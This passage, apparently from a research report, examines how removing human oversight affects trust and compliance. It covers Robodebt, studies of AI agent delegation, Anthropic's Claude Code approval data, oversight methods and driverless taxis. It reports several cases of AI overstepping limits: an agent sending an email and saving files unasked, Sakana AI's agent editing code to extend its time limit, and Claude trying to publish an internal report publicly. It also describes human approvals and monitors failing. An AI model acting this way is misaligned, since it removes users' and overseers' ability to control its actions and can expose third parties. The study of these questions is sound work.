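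Others resisted. Some appealed to a tribunal, which could correct their own debts. It repeatedly rejected the use of averaging, but the scheme continued, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Activists, journalists and legal aid lawyers eventually helped end the scheme. The Royal Commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. It concluded that the scheme "made many people feel like criminals", which in Tyler's terms was a failure of respect as well as accuracy.

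The commission considered the removal of human intervention a key factor in the harm. But Robodebt cannot show how automation alone affects compliance, because the automated demands were also unlawful and often wrong. If staff had averaged incomes by hand, the debts would have been just as unlawful and many would still have been wrong. People might have objected much less to the absence of an official if the software had used accurate fortnightly pay. Robodebt also used fixed rules rather than AI, so it may be weak evidence of how people react to software that exercises something like judgement.

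Comparing stages of the scheme would help only a little. It began with a manual process in 2015, moved online in 2016 and later involved more staff again. If people disputed fewer debts once staff returned, the human contact might have reassured them, but the department might also have made fewer mistakes or pursued different people. Publicity also changed, and the scheme was already under heavy criticism by the end of 2016.

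### From distrust to disobedience

None of the experiments described here lowered people's trust in an automated authority and then measured whether they disobeyed it. The Munich survey links perceived legitimacy to what people said they would do. The tax game and the workplace experiments measured decisions and found that people complied somewhat less with a machine, but they did not show that lower trust was the reason. Less guilt or less worry about being judged could also explain this.

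People with less trust also say they are less willing to comply, but researchers have not yet shown that lower trust reduces actual compliance. The workplace and tax experiments replaced a human authority with a machine. An official who reviews the software's decisions might restore some of the guilt or worry, but only if people believe the official will see what they do.

An effect of distrust should be easiest to detect where refusing to comply has few consequences. A student facing a debt collector will probably pay whether or not the demand seems legitimate, but has more freedom in deciding whether to tell the agency about a new part-time job that it would be unlikely to discover. If automatic decisions weaken voluntary compliance, unreported jobs should increase before unpaid debts do.

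## What users do when AI agents and driverless cars act without approval

Most of the experiments described so far asked people to react to a decision that affected nobody. AI agent users have real files and inboxes at stake, and they can often choose how closely to supervise. If being able to stop an agent makes distrust matter less, distrustful users should be reluctant to give up that power.

### An email sent without asking

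In the laboratory study behind *Assistant or Actor?*, 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech used the agent OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. All had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or a similar agent. They worked on a study computer with invented documents and a test email account, and rated the agent from 1 to 5 after each task.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wish to be asked first |
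|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

In the email task, the AI agent OpenClaw sent the message without showing it to the student first. All 20 students mentioned this when asked what had been most confusing or risky about the task, and 18 wanted a preview. One had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought a person should have reviewed it first. In the schedule task, eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file to their folder without telling them.

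The researchers call this reaction "delegation regret". Users regret that the agent acted beyond what they would have authorised, even when they think it did the job well. Most students rated the email as adequate or good, but it had the lowest success rating of the five tasks, so its quality may explain some of the lower trust.

Trust recovered quickly after the email task, which came second for everyone. The average rating for the third task was slightly higher than for the first. Afterwards, 18 of the 20 students considered OpenClaw riskier than an ordinary chatbot, but none ruled out using it. Nine would use it only for low-risk personal tasks. The regret seems to have affected what students would let the agent do more than whether they would use it.

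The researchers suggest that people want to approve actions that they cannot undo and that other people will see, and that high stakes alone do not make them want this. Their evidence is the assignment check, which had the highest stakes but the lowest demand for approval. But the agent only gave advice in that task. If it had uploaded the assignment, students might have wanted to be asked as much as in the other task. The researchers acknowledge that the two tasks differ in several ways.

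The researchers also attribute the email result partly to the version of OpenClaw they used, which sends emails and writes files without first showing them to the user for approval. No group used a version with this preview step, so the study cannot show how much trust it would have preserved. With only 20 people, the study also could not establish whether the people most worried beforehand reacted most strongly.

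People may differ in how they respond to an agent's autonomy. Nguyen and Nallaperuma (2026), in *Power Calibration and Delegation in Human–Agentic AI Interaction*, propose that autonomy can feel like a benefit, which builds trust, or like a threat to the user's control, which provokes resistance. Either feeling would affect what the user delegates next. They have not yet tested this theory.

### Where people say they would draw the line

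For *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues asked 448 Microsoft software developers where they wanted AI to play the biggest role in their work over the next one to three years, and what they did not want it to handle. Three language models sorted the 1,535 answers by the highest level of autonomy each developer would accept, and two researchers checked a sample.

In 74% of the answers, developers wanted to approve the AI's work before it took effect, or wanted AI only to make suggestions or to stay out of the task. In another 10%, they accepted AI that acts unless they veto it, and in 16% they accepted full automation. Developers were more willing to hand over testing and security checks than coding, and least willing to hand over mentoring, communication and learning.

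Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work, even if the work still needed their approval. One explained that approving a piece of code "puts my name on it". Accountability did not clearly affect whether they would also give up the right to approve the work.

That second step depended on other factors. Across all answers, the average chance that a developer would let AI proceed without required approval was 26%. By the study's estimates, that chance falls to about 21% if the developer identifies with the task one standard deviation more strongly. A one-standard-deviation increase in any one of these other factors raises it: to about 30% for the demands of the task, 31% for experience with AI, and 34% for risk tolerance.

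People may therefore give up a checkpoint because they are overworked, without trusting the AI any more than before. One developer who accepted full automation loved coding but had "simply too much work to do." Choudhuri and colleagues deliberately left trust out of their model to study what people think AI should do rather than what it can do. Their results cannot show whether distrust matters more once approval becomes optional.

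The classification is also rough. One developer wanted tests that a product manager could describe in words before "AI handles it". The study counted this as full automation, although the developer did not say whether anyone would look at the tests before using them.

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed a broader group of 289 US adults who had used AI before. Each participant rated nine of 45 tasks on how much of the task they would want an AI system to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire task), assuming it could do all of it. Travel tasks averaged 2.40 and communication tasks 2.37, compared with 1.95 for physical health and 1.51 for mental health and emotional support. Participants wanted to hand over the entire task in 15% of cases and none of it in 16%.

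Each additional point of trust in the agent on a five-point scale was associated with 0.47 points more automation. Worry about privacy made no clear difference once the model accounted for trust and other attitudes. People trusted a human-AI team (3.43) about as much as a human worker (3.41), and both more than an agent alone (3.02). This fits the idea that human involvement makes up for doubts about the AI, although the survey did not specify the human's role in the team.

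In Wheeler and colleagues' study, people who wanted at least some automation described in their own words how the AI should do the task. They asked the AI to carry out the task itself in almost half of the answers, and asked for review, approval or a similar power in only 8.8%. Wheeler and colleagues still conclude that people often prefer "bounded autonomy", in which the agent does much of the work and a human keeps the final say. Some respondents did describe this, including one who wanted an agent to find times for an appointment but ask before confirming any.

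Every student who used OpenClaw, by contrast, brought up the missing approval. But the students were asked a different question, which required them to name something confusing or risky. Still, people may not think to ask for a checkpoint until they have seen an agent act without one. If so, surveys about imagined agents understate how much people will miss checkpoints.

### Handing over the work but keeping the responsibility

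Having a doctor check an AI system's work protects the patient but gives the doctor another task. Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, interviewed 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany about agents that could organise appointments, referrals, records and discharges. Few such agents were in use, so the interviewees mostly described what they expected.

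Physicians and nurses were generally comfortable with agents doing administrative work, but more worried about clinical tasks that involve risk or professional judgement. Both groups expected to remain responsible for whatever the agent did. A physician said it would be impossible to tell a patient "The AI did it, not me". A nurse said patients would bring their complaints to the staff, even if the staff had not made the decision.

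This responsibility gives clinicians a reason to check everything, which could use up the time the agent saves. One nurse expected that the work "just shifts" from doing tasks to watching the system do them. Another worried about never being able to switch off after a shift, because the agent would still be running. The same nurse also saw the opposite danger, that people stop questioning a system "because it usually works".

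Clinicians might therefore reject an agent that patients would accept, if its safety depended on constant checking by staff who were already busy. Interviews with 25 volunteers cannot show how common these views are, but they reveal the burden of checking, which experiments miss when they include only the people a checkpoint protects.

### Whether users keep approving

According to the AI company Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), experienced users of its programming agent, Claude Code, let it run without manual approval more often than new users did. When Anthropic collected the data, the agent asked for permission before each action by default, but users could turn this off. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with around 750 sessions.

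Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between an instruction and the agent's next stop. Anthropic infers that as people gain experience, they move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary.

The experienced users may instead have been more trusting from the start, since people who distrusted the agent probably gave up long before their 750th session. The interruptions are also weak evidence of careful supervision. In 32% of them, users supplied missing technical information or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users who no longer see permission requests also have to interrupt to say no.

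More recent figures suggest that many users pay little attention to requests for approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of them, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off. By contrast, users rejected 39% of whole plans. Most commands were probably safe, so the 97% approval rate does not prove that users were careless.

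Anthropic commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. At one point, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of a permission request. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. An AI classifier that reviews each action blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Repeated approval seems to have made them less attentive, unless those who saw the most requests were less careful to begin with. In the prediction experiments described earlier, reviewers tended to defer to AI, and the habit of approving may have strengthened that tendency here. The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, but that cannot easily explain why they refused less often as a session went on. Anthropic also used the results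 to justify a change to a product it sells.

In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on its individual and team subscriptions. When the check blocks an action, the agent usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user for approval. It returns to manual approval in general only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Users can interrupt the agent or change the setting, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

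This makes later usage data harder to interpret. Letting the agent run freely was a choice under the old default, but under the new one it may only mean that the person never opened the settings.

None of these figures measures distrust. If distrustful people keep approval requests switched on, distrust may hardly affect whether they use the agent but strongly affect how much they let it do alone.

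### Why approving every step becomes impractical

Suppose an agent needs 300 actions to finish a task and a user takes 15 seconds to read and approve each one. The approvals alone take 75 minutes, and the agent has to wait whenever the user is away. Anthropic's data are consistent with this problem. People were involved in some way in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks, but in only 67% on complex ones.

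Passi and Singh argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that agents lose much of their practical value if users have to review everything. They studied how researchers in a computational biology laboratory tested agents, and they describe three alternatives: steering an agent before it starts, monitoring it while it works, and auditing it afterwards.

Steering means giving the agent context and setting limits, such as which folders it can open, how much computing time it can use and which actions need approval. Steering works only if the user foresees what might go wrong and the limits hold. When the company Sakana AI tested an agent for automating research, some experiments ran past their time limit. The agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

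Monitoring lets a person intervene before an error spreads, but a scrolling record of everything an agent does is too much to follow, so a few well-chosen signs work better. One agent in the laboratory had to work out from video when a fruit fly's legs were on the ground. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so the lead researcher could tell from a simple graph of both whether the agent was measuring the right thing. But even a good sign can miss errors. The graph would still look normal if the agent's labels were all off by one video frame.

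An audit can find mistakes that aren't apparent from the result. Another agent had to calculate the average speed of a group of flies but used the speed of only one. Its answer passed the laboratory's test because that fly happened to move at about the average speed, and the researchers noticed the mistake only when they examined the agent's steps.

Examining agents' actions takes time. Passi and Singh describe a system in which five agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, found that only 20% logged or audited the agents' actions. An audit also can't undo some actions, such as sending an email to a professor.

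Users can also combine steering with approval by telling an agent to ask before certain actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* recommends this kind of mix, in which the agent takes low-risk actions without asking, needs approval for risky ones and is barred from some others.

Agents could need considerably fewer approvals if they asked only before irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions by agents built on its models were irreversible. At that rate, a task with 300 actions would need two or three approvals. Anthropic's own AI model classified the actions for this estimate. Half of the actions were in software engineering, so the share could be much higher for an agent that mostly sends messages.

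People might also pay more attention to permission requests if they received fewer, but they would still have to understand them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle these requests, draws on earlier research to warn that users who see a request do not necessarily understand its consequences.

### People whom the agent never asks

A user's approval does not protect other people an agent affects. Anthropic describes a case inside the company in which a report failed to upload to an internal drive and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated check blocked this and asked the user what to do next.

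The Australian government and the Philadelphia police had not delegated anything to these agents, and no permission setting would have let them refuse. They were more like a veteran whose claim goes through a department's software than a developer using Claude Code. They depended on the companies to notice what had happened and tell them. Officials' statements are not evidence of whether the public came to trust agents less, and none of the surveys described here measured trust before and after the incidents.

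### Cars without a safety operator

Driverless taxis are a clearer case of removing a human, because companies first tested them with a safety operator, an employee who sits in the car and can take over. Once the operator leaves, nobody in the car has the job of correcting its driving.

None of the studies described here compares passengers' trust with and without a safety operator. Comparing people who have ridden in driverless cars with those who have not would be a poor substitute. If riders trust the cars more, the ride may have reassured them, or they may have booked it because they already trusted the cars.

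Passengers' behavior is easier to observe. Waymo, a US company, sells rides in taxis without a human driver, so some people are evidently willing to travel that way. A count of its rides would not show how many people are willing, because a commuter who travels both ways five days a week would account for ten rides, and the count would leave out anyone too frightened to book.

Waymo has published analyses in which its cars were involved in fewer injury crashes than human drivers. A safety operator might therefore add less protection than people assume, but passengers who do not know this may still want one.

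Action by a regulator could raise or lower acceptance. Suppose several driverless taxis broke traffic rules and a regulator barred them from freeways. People would learn from the ban that the cars had broken the rules, which might increase distrust. They would also learn that a regulator was watching and could take the cars off the road, which might strengthen their belief that someone enforces those rules. Researchers could not separate these effects using ride numbers alone, because longer trips without the freeway would also lead some passengers to stop booking.
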